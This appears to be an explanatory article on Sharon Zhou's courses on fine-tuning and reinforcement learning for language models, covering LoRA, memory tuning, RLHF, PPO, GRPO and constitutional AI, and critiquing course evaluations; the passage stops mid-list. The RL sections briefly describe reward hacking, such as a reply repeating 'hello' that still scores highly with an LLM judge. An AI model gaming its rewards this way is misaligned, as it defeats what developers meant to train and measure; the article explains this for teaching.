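# Sharon Zhou's Courses on Fine-Tuning and Deploying Large Language Models

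## Which courses on language models has Sharon Zhou taught?

Sharon Zhou, a computer scientist and vice president of AI at the chipmaker AMD, has taught four courses on large language models (LLMs) since 2023 with DeepLearning.AI, an online education company founded by Andrew Ng. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions, write code or use tools. Three of the courses cover training an existing model further to change its behavior: *Finetuning Large Language Models* (2023), *Improving Accuracy of LLM Applications* (2024, with Amit Sangani of Meta) and *Fine-tuning & RL for LLMs* (2025). The most recent, *Transformers in Practice* (2026), explains how a trained model produces text and how to run it efficiently.

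Zhou taught image generation before she taught language models. According to O'Reilly's biography of her, she earned a bachelor's degree in classics and computer science at Harvard, worked as a product manager at Google, and then did a doctorate at Stanford, advised by Ng and co-advised by Stefano Ermon. As an adjunct member of the Stanford faculty, she led a 50-person research group and taught generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes fake images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Her earlier online courses covered GANs and diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step.

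In 2022, Zhou and Greg Diamos, a former software architect at Nvidia, founded Lamini, a startup whose platform let companies adapt LLMs to their own private data. AMD hired Zhou and several of her colleagues in June 2025. An AMD spokesperson told the trade publication CRN that AMD had only hired staff and had not acquired Lamini. According to CRN's *AMD Hires Team Behind Instinct-Boosting AI ISV Lamini*, neither side explained what would happen to the startup.

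### Why a pretrained model needs more training

What an LLM has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They start out random. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. Zhou describes this stage in the first article of a 2026 series for O'Reilly. Developers track progress with perplexity, which is roughly the model's average uncertainty per token. Formally, it is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and 50 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 50 tokens.

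The final pretraining run can use thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for more than a month, and developers often throw out 90% or more of the text they collected. One sentence in Zhou's article implies that pretraining uses hundreds of millions of tokens, which is too low by a factor of a thousand or more. The introduction to her 2023 course puts the amount at hundreds of billions of words, or even over a trillion.

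Zhou's main example of what pretraining leaves undone is GPT-3, the model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI introduced in June 2020. Someone who typed "Why do people like golden retrievers?" might get back "Why do people like labrador retrievers?", then the same question about poodles, then a headline offering ten reasons to adopt a dog. This is useless as an answer, but it is a reasonable continuation of a web page full of links to common questions, and GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages.

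GPT-3's weights still contained the facts about dogs. Researchers could get at them by typing a couple of similar questions with answers before the real question, and GPT-3 would usually follow the pattern and answer. This is few-shot prompting, a kind of prompt engineering, which means rewording or extending the input to get a better output without changing the weights. The method was brittle. A stray space after the final "A:" could split the text into different tokens, and GPT-3 might then repeat the word "dogs" endlessly. So the case for further training rests more on reliability and ease of use than on the pretrained model being unable to answer.

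The golden retriever replies illustrate what GPT-3 might produce, but Zhou also runs the comparison live. In a lab whose transcript survives in a reposted copy of *Finetuning Large Language Models*, she asks Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to tell her how to train her dog to sit. The pretrained version returns similar requests, about teaching the dog to come and to heel. The version that Meta trained further for conversation gives a step-by-step guide, though it starts by completing her sentence with "on command" until she marks where the instruction begins and ends. One prompt is a small test, but the two versions share their pretraining, so the later training is the obvious explanation for the difference.

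That later training is called post-training, and it covers everything after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves. Its two main forms are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often of example prompts with ideal responses. In RL, the model tries out responses, receives scores, and shifts towards the kind that score well. Zhou's rule of thumb is that factual knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, while post-training determines which knowledge the model draws on, its tone, what it refuses, and whether it works through a problem before answering. An ordinary post-training run needs tens to hundreds of GPUs for several days. She estimates that for models that reason at length, post-training can easily account for half of all the computing used.

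All the courses also use the terms "hallucination" and "retrieval-augmented generation" (RAG). A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Zhou's example in 2023 is a model trained on data about her that gives its first name as Bob. RAG connects a model to a search system, which picks relevant passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. In a March 2026 podcast for O'Reilly, Zhou gives two reasons for selecting passages: a prompt can hold only a limited amount of text, and irrelevant material can distract the model. In the 2023 course, she warns that the search can also miss the right passage or fetch a wrong one. Unlike fine-tuning, RAG and prompt engineering don't change the model's weights.

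### The courses, from 2023 to 2026

| Course | Released | Length | What learners should already know | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Finetuning Large Language Models* | 23 August 2023 | 1 h 35 min; 9 videos, 6 with code | Python and a deep learning framework such as PyTorch | Lamini |
| *Improving Accuracy of LLM Applications* | 14 August 2024 | 1 h 41 min; 7 videos, 4 with code | Intermediate Python; familiarity with LLMs | Lamini and Meta |
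| *Fine-tuning & RL for LLMs* | 28 October 2025 | 6 h 10 min; 43 videos, 6 graded assignments | Strong Python; a basic idea of how LLMs work | AMD |
| *Transformers in Practice* | May 2026 | 3 h 8 min; 19 videos, 6 graded assignments | Use of LLMs by chat or from code; basic neural network concepts | AMD |

The 2023 course, *Finetuning Large Language Models*, is for people who have prompted a model but never trained one. Its lessons start with why and when to fine-tune, then cover instruction fine-tuning (which teaches a model to follow requests), data preparation, training and evaluation. The exercises use models far smaller than GPT-3. A learner's notes from July 2025, also titled *Finetuning Large Language Models* (2025), include code for open models with 70 million and 410 million weights.

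Throughout the 2024 course *Improving Accuracy of LLM Applications*, learners work on one application, a tool that uses a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights to turn plain-English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They provoke hallucinations, set up an evaluation (test inputs and a method of grading the outputs), improve the prompts, and then fine-tune the model. The fine-tuning lessons include memory tuning, Lamini's method for storing specific facts in a model.

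*Fine-tuning & RL for LLMs* is Zhou's most comprehensive course on the subject and is more than three times as long as either short course. It is the only one of the four with lessons devoted to reinforcement learning. The first of its five modules explains where post-training fits in a model's lifecycle, and the others cover the core techniques, evaluation, data and production. The course is also meant for a wider audience, which includes engineers, data scientists and students as well as product managers and technical leaders who have to decide whether post-training is worth the money. Most videos last between four and ten minutes, so they cover individual topics briefly. The lesson on reward hacking, where a model earns high scores in training without doing what the scores were meant to measure, is just under five minutes long.

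*Transformers in Practice* is about the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs. It covers how a model selects one token at a time, why hallucinations arise in that process, and which techniques make a model faster or cheaper to run on GPUs, but it has no lesson on training one. Blockchain.News' *Transformers in Practice Tackles LLM Pitfalls* (2026) dates the course's announcement to 12 May 2026.

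Public enrolment figures are incomplete. In late May 2026, Coursera, which also carries the two short courses, listed 44,842 enrolments for *Finetuning Large Language Models* (2023) and 134,043 learners across six courses by Zhou, some of them about image generation. It gives no enrolment figure for *Improving Accuracy of LLM Applications*, which has 10 reviews, compared with 616 for the 2023 course. Coursera's figures exclude people who learned on DeepLearning.AI's own site and don't show how many learners finished.

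### The AWS course on similar ground

Zhou did not teach *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, a larger DeepLearning.AI course with overlapping content. Its instructors were Antje Barth, Chris Fregly, Shelbee Eigenbrode and Mike Chambers, all of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Barth (2023) announced the course on 28 June 2023, two months before Zhou's first LLM course. In May 2026 Coursera listed 436,084 enrolments for it, nearly ten times the figure for Zhou's 2023 course.

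*Generative AI with Large Language Models* lasts three weeks and, by AWS's count, has about 16 hours of material. The first week covers how LLMs work. The second teaches fine-tuning, including methods that often need only a single GPU, and learners compare the results with those of prompting alone. The third covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on people's preferences scores the LLM's output. According to one learner's notes, *Week 3 Part 1*, the aim is helpful, honest and harmless answers, and toxic or dangerous output comes from the internet text used in pretraining. In the last lab, learners use RLHF to make a model less harmful and measure how harmful it is before and after. A course directory also lists a lesson on responsible AI near the end.

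The AWS course is broader, covering a project from choosing a model to building it into a product. Zhou's 2025 course has nearly as many videos, 43 to the AWS course's 47, but focuses on post-training alone. It includes much more on evaluation and on deciding whether to deploy a newly trained model.

### Commercial ties

Zhou taught fine-tuning while she was chief executive of Lamini, which sold fine-tuning services. The company helped create the 2023 course and used the launch to promote its product. *Finetuning LLMs with our CEO Sharon Zhou & Andrew Ng* (2023) says that Lamini makes fine-tuning "super simple" with a couple of lines of code. The labs use Lamini's software alongside free tools from Meta and Hugging Face, and Zhou introduces the software as a library that she has been developing with her team.

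In his introduction to *Improving Accuracy of LLM Applications*, Ng discloses that he made a seed investment in Lamini. A few minutes later, Zhou recommends the company's memory tuning as a new frontier of factual accuracy. CRN also lists Ng and AMD's venture arm among the investors in Lamini's $25 million funding round of 2024. AMD had supplied Lamini's hardware since at least 2023, when the startup revealed that it was running on more than 100 AMD GPUs. AMD now employs Zhou and is the partner on both of her latest courses. The labs of the 2025 course run on AMD GPUs, though DeepLearning.AI describes the methods as independent of the hardware.

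Relying on one company's service caused problems for learners. Users of DeepLearning.AI's forum, *Short Course Q&A Improving Accuracy of LLM Applications*, reported that Lamini was down in June 2025 and that the 2024 course was still down in July.

These interests are a good reason to look for outside evidence on how much fine-tuning achieves, especially memory tuning, but not to dismiss the teaching entirely. Most of the methods did not originate with Lamini. In the same 2024 introduction, Ng recommends fine-tuning only after simpler options have run out, and Zhou agrees.

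Zhou has continued to cover this material since leaving Lamini. Her book *AI Post-training* is forthcoming from O'Reilly, with the 2025 course as its companion. The 2026 article series covers the same topics more briefly. In the second instalment, Zhou compares reinforcement learning, where a model learns by experiment and feedback, with supervised fine-tuning, where it learns by imitation. Her advice to companies has become more cautious. In its 2023 announcement, Lamini promised that learners would be able to fine-tune thousands of new models, each within minutes. In the March 2026 podcast, Zhou advises the average enterprise against doing much of its own post-training, because running it stably on many GPUs takes so much infrastructure work. She still thinks companies should learn how the process works.

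## When do the courses say to fine-tune a model, and does it make answers more accurate?

Zhou's courses recommend trying cheaper methods before fine-tuning. In the 2024 course, a developer first builds the application and improves the prompt, perhaps adding self-reflection, in which the model sees its own error and tries again. The developer then writes test questions with correct answers and measures how often the application gets them right. If the score is good enough, the developer stops there. Fine-tuning is for applications whose accuracy has stalled after a lot of work on the prompt. Ng's summary of the course puts the test questions before the prompt work, which is more practical because a developer without a score can't tell whether a new prompt has helped.

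Zhou gives rough figures for the accuracy of each method on text-to-SQL, the course's example task. A learner's copy of the course material, *Improving Accuracy of LLM Applications*, lists 26% for prompt engineering, up to 40% with self-reflection, 50% with RAG and 40–60% with instruction fine-tuning. Zhou presents these figures as Lamini's experience, not as results of a controlled comparison. By these figures, instruction fine-tuning is about as accurate as RAG. The promised 95% accuracy depends on memory tuning, the method Lamini sold.

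Zhou also points out in the 2024 lesson *Finetuning, PEFT, & Memory Tuning* that a training set can hold far more data than a prompt, and that filling a long prompt for every query can cost more than training once. Fine-tuning also makes a model keep to a format. Coursera's description of the 2023 course adds that fine-tuning can teach a model style, form and new knowledge. Researchers have found the claim about new knowledge much harder to support than the claims about style and form.

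### The procedure

The 2023 course fine-tunes a model on 1,400 questions and answers about Lamini. In the lesson *Data Preparation*, Zhou uses a fixed template to join each question and its answer into one text. A tokenizer then turns the text into numbers, one for each token. For example, the common ending "ing" becomes 278. Each model has its own tokenizer, and using another model's tokenizer produces numbers that correspond to the wrong text.

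Models process examples in batches, and every example in a batch must have the same length. Padding lengthens the short ones with a dummy token. Truncation cuts the long ones from the right or the left, depending on which end of the prompt holds the important part. Zhou then sets aside a random 10% of the examples (140) for testing, which leaves 1,260 for training.

Zhou ranks quality first when choosing fine-tuning data, because a model trained on bad answers will imitate them. Variety comes second, using real examples rather than generated ones third, and quantity last. The model has already learned a lot in pretraining, so a modest dataset can be enough.

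Training works by comparing the model's predictions with the answer it should have given. For a prompt *x* and a response of *T* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*_T, the usual loss is

L = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*y*_t | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_{t−1})

This is the same average of −ln *p* that perplexity is based on, taken over the response alone. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, 0.9 gives 0.11, and 1 gives 0. Backpropagation then calculates the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Zhou explains in *Fine Tuning Math*, a lesson in the 2025 course, that an optimizer uses these gradients to decide the direction and size of each change. In the simplest version, every weight *w* becomes *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is the learning rate and *L* is the loss. The cycle repeats for each batch, usually over several passes through the data.

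The lab in *Training Process* shows roughly how much training this takes. Zhou first trains a model with 70 million weights for three steps, on one example each, and its answer to a test question about Lamini hardly changes. A version trained twice on all 1,260 examples gives a nearly correct answer but then repeats itself. A fine-tuned model with 2.8 billion weights answers cleanly. Zhou presents the comparison as a demonstration, and it covers only one question.

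### LoRA

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the training software has to keep gradients and other working values for each of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It leaves the original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*. The product *BA* is the same size as *W*, but it can only represent changes that combine eight patterns. LoRA therefore relies on the assumption that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change. After training, a developer can permanently add *BA* to *W*, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

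Zhou says in the 2024 lesson that such techniques cut the cost of fine-tuning by around 10,000 times. That overstates the saving. In the original 2021 LoRA paper, Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA trained 10,000 times fewer weights than full fine-tuning of GPT-3 but still needed about a third of the GPU memory. The computer still has to run every example through the whole model.

### The text-to-SQL example

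The 2024 course applies this to a table of 600 NBA players, with columns such as team, age, weight and salary. Llama 3 8B receives the user's question, the column names and sample values, then writes a query that the database runs.

Some of the untuned model's queries don't run. When asked for the median weight, it writes a query for an average and leaves out a closing bracket. When Zhou gives it the database's error message and asks for a correction, it returns the same query. Other queries run but give wrong answers, such as a count of 476 players. In Lamini's tutorial for the example, the model names Saddiq Bey, who earns $4,556,983, as the highest-paid player, although Stephen Curry earns $51,915,615. The table stores salaries as text, with dollar signs and commas, so a query has to convert them to numbers before sorting them.

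In the lesson *Create an Evaluation*, Zhou tests the model on 20 questions, each with a reference query. The grading program runs both queries and compares the results. If the results don't match exactly, it prompts Llama 3 8B to check whether they are almost identical or convey the same information. This second check accepts a correct result whose columns are in a different order, but it relies on a small model to evaluate the same kind of work it produces itself. According to a note in the code, an earlier prompt, which checked whether the results were identical, was too strict.

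Lamini's developers read the answers that the grading program marked wrong to see whether the model or the program had made the mistake. This can identify correct answers that were marked wrong, but it won't catch wrong answers that the program accepted. On the first run, 11 of the 20 queries (55%) were valid SQL and 6 (30%) were correct.

Zhou then has the model write its own training data, with the queries written before the questions. A program picks three of the test questions at random and shows them to Llama 3 with their queries and the table's columns. The model explains its plan and writes two similar but different queries. The program drops any query that doesn't run, and a second prompt asks the model for a question that each remaining query answers. Repeating this with different samples makes the data varied. This departs from Zhou's 2023 preference for real data, though checking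 whether a query runs is much easier than checking most kinds of generated text.

In the lesson *Generate Data & Finetune*, Zhou traces the tuned model's mistakes to a poor first batch of data, which paired a question about the 75th percentile of salaries with a query about height and average weight, and a question about median weight with a query about colleges. She generates more examples, then filters out duplicates, queries that fail or return nothing, queries involving null values, and queries that average heights or salaries without converting them from text. Some faults need to be corrected by hand. The training data also had so many queries sorted in descending order that the model used that order everywhere, and Zhou says that even one or two ascending examples help.

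The course's introduction promises to raise accuracy from about 30% to 95% with 128 examples and about 30 minutes of training, for a few dollars. In Lamini's tutorial, accuracy rose from 25% to 75% after about 20 minutes spent writing 20 queries, then to 95% after about an hour of generating and cleaning data. The introduction's 30 minutes cover a single training run. Lamini needed more than 30 runs to reach 95%, along with repeated changes to the training data, the test questions and the grading.

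The test doesn't show how well the tuned model handles new questions, because the test questions were also in the training data. After saving the generated examples, the course's program adds the entire test set to the same file. In the video, the program makes ten requests for two queries each and saves 27 examples, which is consistent with seven new ones plus the 20 test questions. The final, cleaned dataset still contains the median-weight question, now with a correct query, and Zhou uses that question to show that the tuned model has improved. In 2023, she kept the training and test sets separate.

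Zhou tries one question, about the median age of the Chicago Bulls, that she says doesn't really appear in the training data. The tuned model correctly looks for a median. But Lamini's test set includes the same question about the Miami Heat, and only the team's name needs to change in the query. The result shows that the model can adapt a pattern, which is useful in a company where people keep asking similar questions, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar ones.

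The test is also so small that even if all 20 questions had been new to the model, 19 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 76% to 99%. Choosing the best of many models on the same questions also tends to inflate the score. Lamini later added harder questions, and Zhou ends the lesson by running the final model on an expanded set, where she reports a dramatic improvement without reading out a percentage. The improvement is probably real, since the untuned model often failed to write a query that would run, but this experiment can't establish 95% accuracy in normal use.

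### Memory tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning reduces a model's average error, or loss, over all the examples, so the model can have a low loss and still give some probability to wrong facts. Lamini's memory tuning addresses this by continuing to train on chosen facts until their loss is almost zero. Zhou's example is the year a man named Dave Aguilar climbed the Golden Gate Bridge. A model might rate 1981, the right answer, as likely but also give some probability to 1970. If it gives 1981 a probability of 0.6 and picks at random according to its probabilities, it will be wrong four times in ten. After memory tuning, 1981 is practically the only option left.

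Training for that long is expensive and can damage the model's other abilities. *Getting the Facts Right*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the method, warns in particular of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on others. *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Li, Consul and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "mixture of memory experts" as a solution. Zhou and her co-authors all worked at Lamini. Their design adds around a million small LoRA adapters to an existing model, each able to store some of the facts. For each query, the model finds the few adapters that seem relevant and combines them with its normal weights. The others stay inactive, so the model can store a great deal without becoming much slower.

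The paper's main experiments use random numbers as the facts to learn. Because these have no pattern, a model can only reproduce them by memorizing them, and Li and colleagues found that their models did this easily. They conclude that creativity doesn't make hallucination unavoidable, and that one major cause of hallucination is stopping training while the loss on individual facts is still too high. The experiments show that a model can store exact facts. To use them, it may also need to handle a question that is worded differently or combine two facts in one answer.

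Zhou also gives figures for teaching a model a thousand facts on one GPU. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning takes 2.5 minutes and reaches about 50% accuracy. Memory tuning takes four hours in its basic form and one minute with Lamini's optimizations, which is 240 times faster. By her figures, the optimizations reduce computation only about 80-fold, from 1.9 exaflops to 24 petaflops.

Lamini's *How a Fortune 500 slashed hallucinations to create 94.7% accurate LLM agents* reports results from a customer's text-to-SQL system. Lamini's *Text-to-SQL* defines accuracy as the share of test questions for which the model writes a valid query that correctly answers the user. The measure is sensible, but the 94.7% is Lamini's own figure for its own product.

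Mariya Mansurova, a data analyst with no ties to Lamini, tried the service in January 2025 and described the results in *The Next Frontier in LLM Accuracy*, published in Towards Data Science. The untuned Llama 3.1 8B wrote no valid queries for Mansurova's database of online shoppers. After training on 200 generated examples, it answered five of ten test questions correctly. Mansurova checked each failure and found gaps and contradictions in the training data, such as two examples that calculated the fraud rate in different ways. After training on 241 corrected examples with three times as many steps, the model gave nine answers that the grader accepted. The tenth query matched the reference exactly, but the database approximates percentiles and returned a slightly different result each time, so Mansurova counted it as correct too.

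This is better evidence than the course's own test, because Mansurova avoided adding near-copies of the test questions to the training data. Still, the test had only ten questions, and the corrections were aimed at the ones the model had got wrong. The test also can't show how much of the gain came from memory tuning, because it didn't include a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same improved data. At the listed price of $1 a step, the second training run alone would have cost $150, far more than the few dollars the course mentions.

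### Can fine-tuning cause hallucinations?

A month before Lamini's paper, Gekhman and colleagues had published a warning in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They checked which facts a model already knew by asking it each question repeatedly, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before. The increase was roughly linear. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the new facts by then.

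One explanation is that, besides teaching facts, such examples repeatedly make a model give answers it has no basis for, so it may learn to produce plausible answers whether or not it knows them. In 2026, Zhou similarly warned that training a model on a version of a software library that was absent from its pretraining can teach it to make things up. That warning is more cautious than the promise of new knowledge in the 2023 course description.

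Pletenev and colleagues later found similar damage with LoRA in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?* (2025). They taught new facts to Llama 3.1 8B, the model Mansurova used. Mixing known facts into the training data gave the best results, but the tuned model still did worse on general question-answering tests. It also became more confident and rarely declined to answer.

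The results of Gekhman and colleagues favor stopping training early or leaving out facts that the model doesn't know, while memory tuning continues until the model has learned those facts perfectly. Both sets of results can be right, since a model may recall every fact in its training data yet become less reliable about everything else. In its announcement of memory tuning, Lamini says that the method avoids this trade-off by aiming for zero error on chosen facts while preserving the model's general abilities. Separate adapters could plausibly help, because a fact stored in one adapter needn't affect a question that activates others. Pletenev and colleagues used a single ordinary adapter, so their results don't rule this out. An independent test would have to measure accuracy on both the new facts and a broad range of old ones.

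The text-to-SQL example can't show whether fine-tuning is a reliable way to add facts, because the task requires little new knowledge. Zhou points out that Llama 3 already knows SQL, and the prompt supplies the names and formats of the columns. Training mostly teaches the model to apply what it knows to one table, such as by converting salaries to numbers. Fine-tuning can therefore make answers to a narrow, repeated task much more accurate, even if it is a risky way to add facts. For facts that are new or change often, RAG is the safer first choice because a company can correct a document without retraining the model.

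Producing one successful model in this example also took dozens of training runs, hand-corrected data and repeated changes to the tests. That adds to the case for Zhou's 2026 advice that most enterprises shouldn't do much of their own post-training.

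## How do the courses teach training a model from feedback?

Fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score the model's own answers. In the 2025 course, Zhou explains the difference by comparing it to cooking pasta. In fine-tuning, the model copies grandma's recipe and gets a grade on every step, such as boiling the salted water and timing the pasta by the packet. In RL, the model can cook the pasta any way, and only the finished dish gets a grade.

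This freedom lets a model find a better method than the one people would have shown it, or an odd one that happens to score well, such as throwing all the pasta in the air, in Zhou's example. A learner's notes, *Fine-Tuning vs Reinforcement Learning*, add that RL takes more computing power than fine-tuning, is less stable, and can collapse during a long run.

The fine-tuning loss covers every token, but in reinforcement learning a response of several hundred tokens may get a single score, and the training procedure has to determine which tokens contributed to that score.

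### Where the scores come from

The easiest scores to trust come from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right. In the lesson *Key Components to Making Fine-tuning and RL Work*, the model has to work out how many apples Carly has left if she starts with eight, buys two and sells five. The grader gives points for the correct answer, five, and can also reward the model for marking its final answer with tags, which a program needs to find it. It gives some credit for showing the work too, so RL can grade some of the steps, but a simple text search can't check whether the work makes sense.

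The model trains in an RL environment, which combines the prompts and graders with any tools it may use, such as a calculator, a search service or a folder of code. Zhou recommends making the environment as close to real use as possible, except for outside services, which intensive training can flood with requests.

Some checks are slow. In her second O'Reilly article, Zhou writes that testing a new drug combination could take years of lab work, and benchmarking GPU code could take days. Developers then have to use the accurate check sparingly or train on a faster, less reliable substitute.

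Other questions have no answer to check. For a question like how Carly feels, the course uses a second LLM as a judge, which might score the reply for politeness, enthusiasm and engagement. Such judges are easy to exploit. In Zhou's example of reward hacking, a reply that only repeats "hello" still gets high scores. In her article, Zhou suggests asking the judge to score each quality in a separate request and then combining the scores, perhaps counting accuracy three times as much as tone. This makes it harder for a reply to score well on everything at once, but if the same judge answers every request, its biases can affect all the scores.

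### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People can judge qualities such as tone, but they can't grade every response in a training run. RLHF therefore uses a reward model that predicts their judgments. Zhou teaches the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods led to ChatGPT. It has three stages, and Manning's *Alignment through principles* gives the number of prompts in each:

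1. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. People ranked them, and OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings.
3. The model wrote new responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and RL made high-scoring responses more likely.

OpenAI asked for rankings because people score responses inconsistently. One person's two stars may be another's five, but people agree much more often about which of two responses is better. Ranking *K* responses produces *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 responses give 6 pairs and 9 give 36. Zhou estimates that 33,000 prompts produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These comparisons provide less information than the same number of separate judgments, because ranking A above B and B above C implies ranking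 A above C.

The reward model gives each response a score, *r*. *Lecture 8*, part of a course on post-training by the researcher Nathan Lambert, traces the link between scores and comparisons to a 1952 formula by Bradley and Terry. It sets the probability that a person prefers one response to another at σ(*r*_preferred − *r*_other), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. The loss for each pair is

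L = −log σ(*r*_preferred − *r*_other)

where log is the natural logarithm. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response is 2 points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is 2 points behind, the loss rises to 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss.

Zhou writes that a reward model trained this way can output absolute scores, but the loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the loss. Jian Hu and Weixun Wang describe the usual remedy, which is to shift the scores after training so that a set of reference responses averages zero.

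A more serious limitation is that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and everything else that influenced the ranking. *Lecture 8* lists the rater's culture and even the software they used among these influences. A reward model can therefore predict the rankings well and still reward qualities nobody meant to encourage.

In the third stage, RL looks for the model that maximizes

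E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's response, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score. E means the average over many prompts and responses. The model in training is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before RL began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much π differs from π_ref. It is the average, over responses written by π, of ln[π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)], which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same response. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalized. If π is four times as likely as π_ref to write a certain response, the logarithm is 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.14 points.

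This penalty, the subject of Lambert's *Lecture 10*, keeps the model from forgetting what it learned earlier and keeps its responses fairly close to the kind that people ranked, where the reward model is most reliable. If β is too high, the model hardly improves, and if it is too low, the model can drift towards strange responses that the reward model scores too highly.

### PPO and GRPO

The objective defines what to maximize, and an RL algorithm determines how to change the weights. The simplest such algorithm, REINFORCE, makes a response more likely in proportion to its score. These updates are noisy because a score of 7 could be excellent for one prompt and poor for another.

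Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, adds a second model, called the critic, that predicts a response's score. In Zhou's example, the critic predicts a score of 5 and the response gets 7, so the training signal, called the advantage, is +2. The critic predicts the score at every token, so PPO can give different parts of a response different amounts of credit.

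PPO also limits each update. For each token, it maximizes

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*)

where *A* is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. Suppose a good token had a probability of 0.30. Raising it to 0.36 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no extra gain. For a bad token, there is nothing to gain from going below 0.24. Zhou writes that the model can't change too much in one step, which is slightly too strong, since clipping removes the incentive for a large change without forbidding it.

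*PPO vs GRPO*, a learner's notes on the same two algorithms, defines ρ as a comparison with a frozen reference model. This confuses ρ with a separate safeguard, the KL penalty, which does use the frozen model. In standard PPO, ρ compares the model with its own recent version, which changes with every round of new responses.

RLHF with PPO can involve four models: the one in training, its frozen copy, the critic and the reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, removes the critic. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score replaces the critic's prediction. Stable Lab gives the advantage of response *i* as

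*A*_i = (*r*_i − μ)/*s*

where μ is the group's mean score and *s* is its standard deviation. Zhou's example is a group of eight responses, three of them good. If a verifier gives those three a score of 1 and the other five a score of 0, the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. Training then makes the three more likely and the five less likely.

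The formula also implies that GRPO works best on problems the model solves some of the time. If only one of the eight responses is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces any useless steps that came before it. This matters more as tasks get longer. According to *GRPO without the maths* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai went back to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Its software was splitting very long attempts into parts, and attempts at the same prompt could end up with different numbers of parts, of very different lengths. A critic let Z.ai train on each attempt individually. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*,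 notes that developers usually choose GRPO when a verifier supplies the scores and PPO for RLHF, though either algorithm works with either kind of score. Zhou also presents GRPO as a simpler option, not a replacement for PPO.

### Learning from preferences without RL

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs of responses as RLHF but needs no reward model and no RL. Its inventors showed that, for the RLHF objective, a response's reward can be worked out from how much more likely the best possible model is to write it than the starting model. Developers can therefore put the LLM's own probabilities into the reward model's loss and train the LLM directly:

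L = −log σ(β ln[π(*y*_preferred)/π_ref(*y*_preferred)] − β ln[π(*y*_other)/π_ref(*y*_other)])

Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other one, compared with the starting model. In theory, DPO and RLHF reach the same result, but only with unlimited preference data and other ideal conditions. Zhou writes that DPO is popular with small teams because it is easy to run, but that it often does worse on hard tasks because it learns from a fixed set of responses and can't try new ones.

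The 2025 course, *Fine-tuning & RL for LLMs*, doesn't appear to teach DPO. Its description lists RLHF, reward modeling, PPO and GRPO, and no lesson title mentions DPO, although Zhou may bring it up in passing. Learners can study DPO in *Post-training of LLMs* (2025), a course Zhou didn't teach, which DeepLearning.AI made with the University of Washington and the startup NexusFlow.

### Constitutional AI

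Collecting new human rankings every time a company changes its rules is slow and expensive. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of them with judgments by an LLM that follows written principles. Zhou's course applies it to a customer support agent. According to a learner's notes, *Post Training Example*, a user who has forgotten a password asks the agent to verify them by their social security number, and the agent asks for the full number. It should refuse and suggest a safer way to verify the user. Training it to do so takes four steps:

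1. The developer writes the constitution. One rule is to avoid requesting or exposing sensitive personal data, and another is to decline unsafe requests briefly and offer an alternative.
2. A judge model criticizes the agent's unsafe reply by these rules and rewrites it.
3. The developer fine-tunes the agent on many such rewritten replies.
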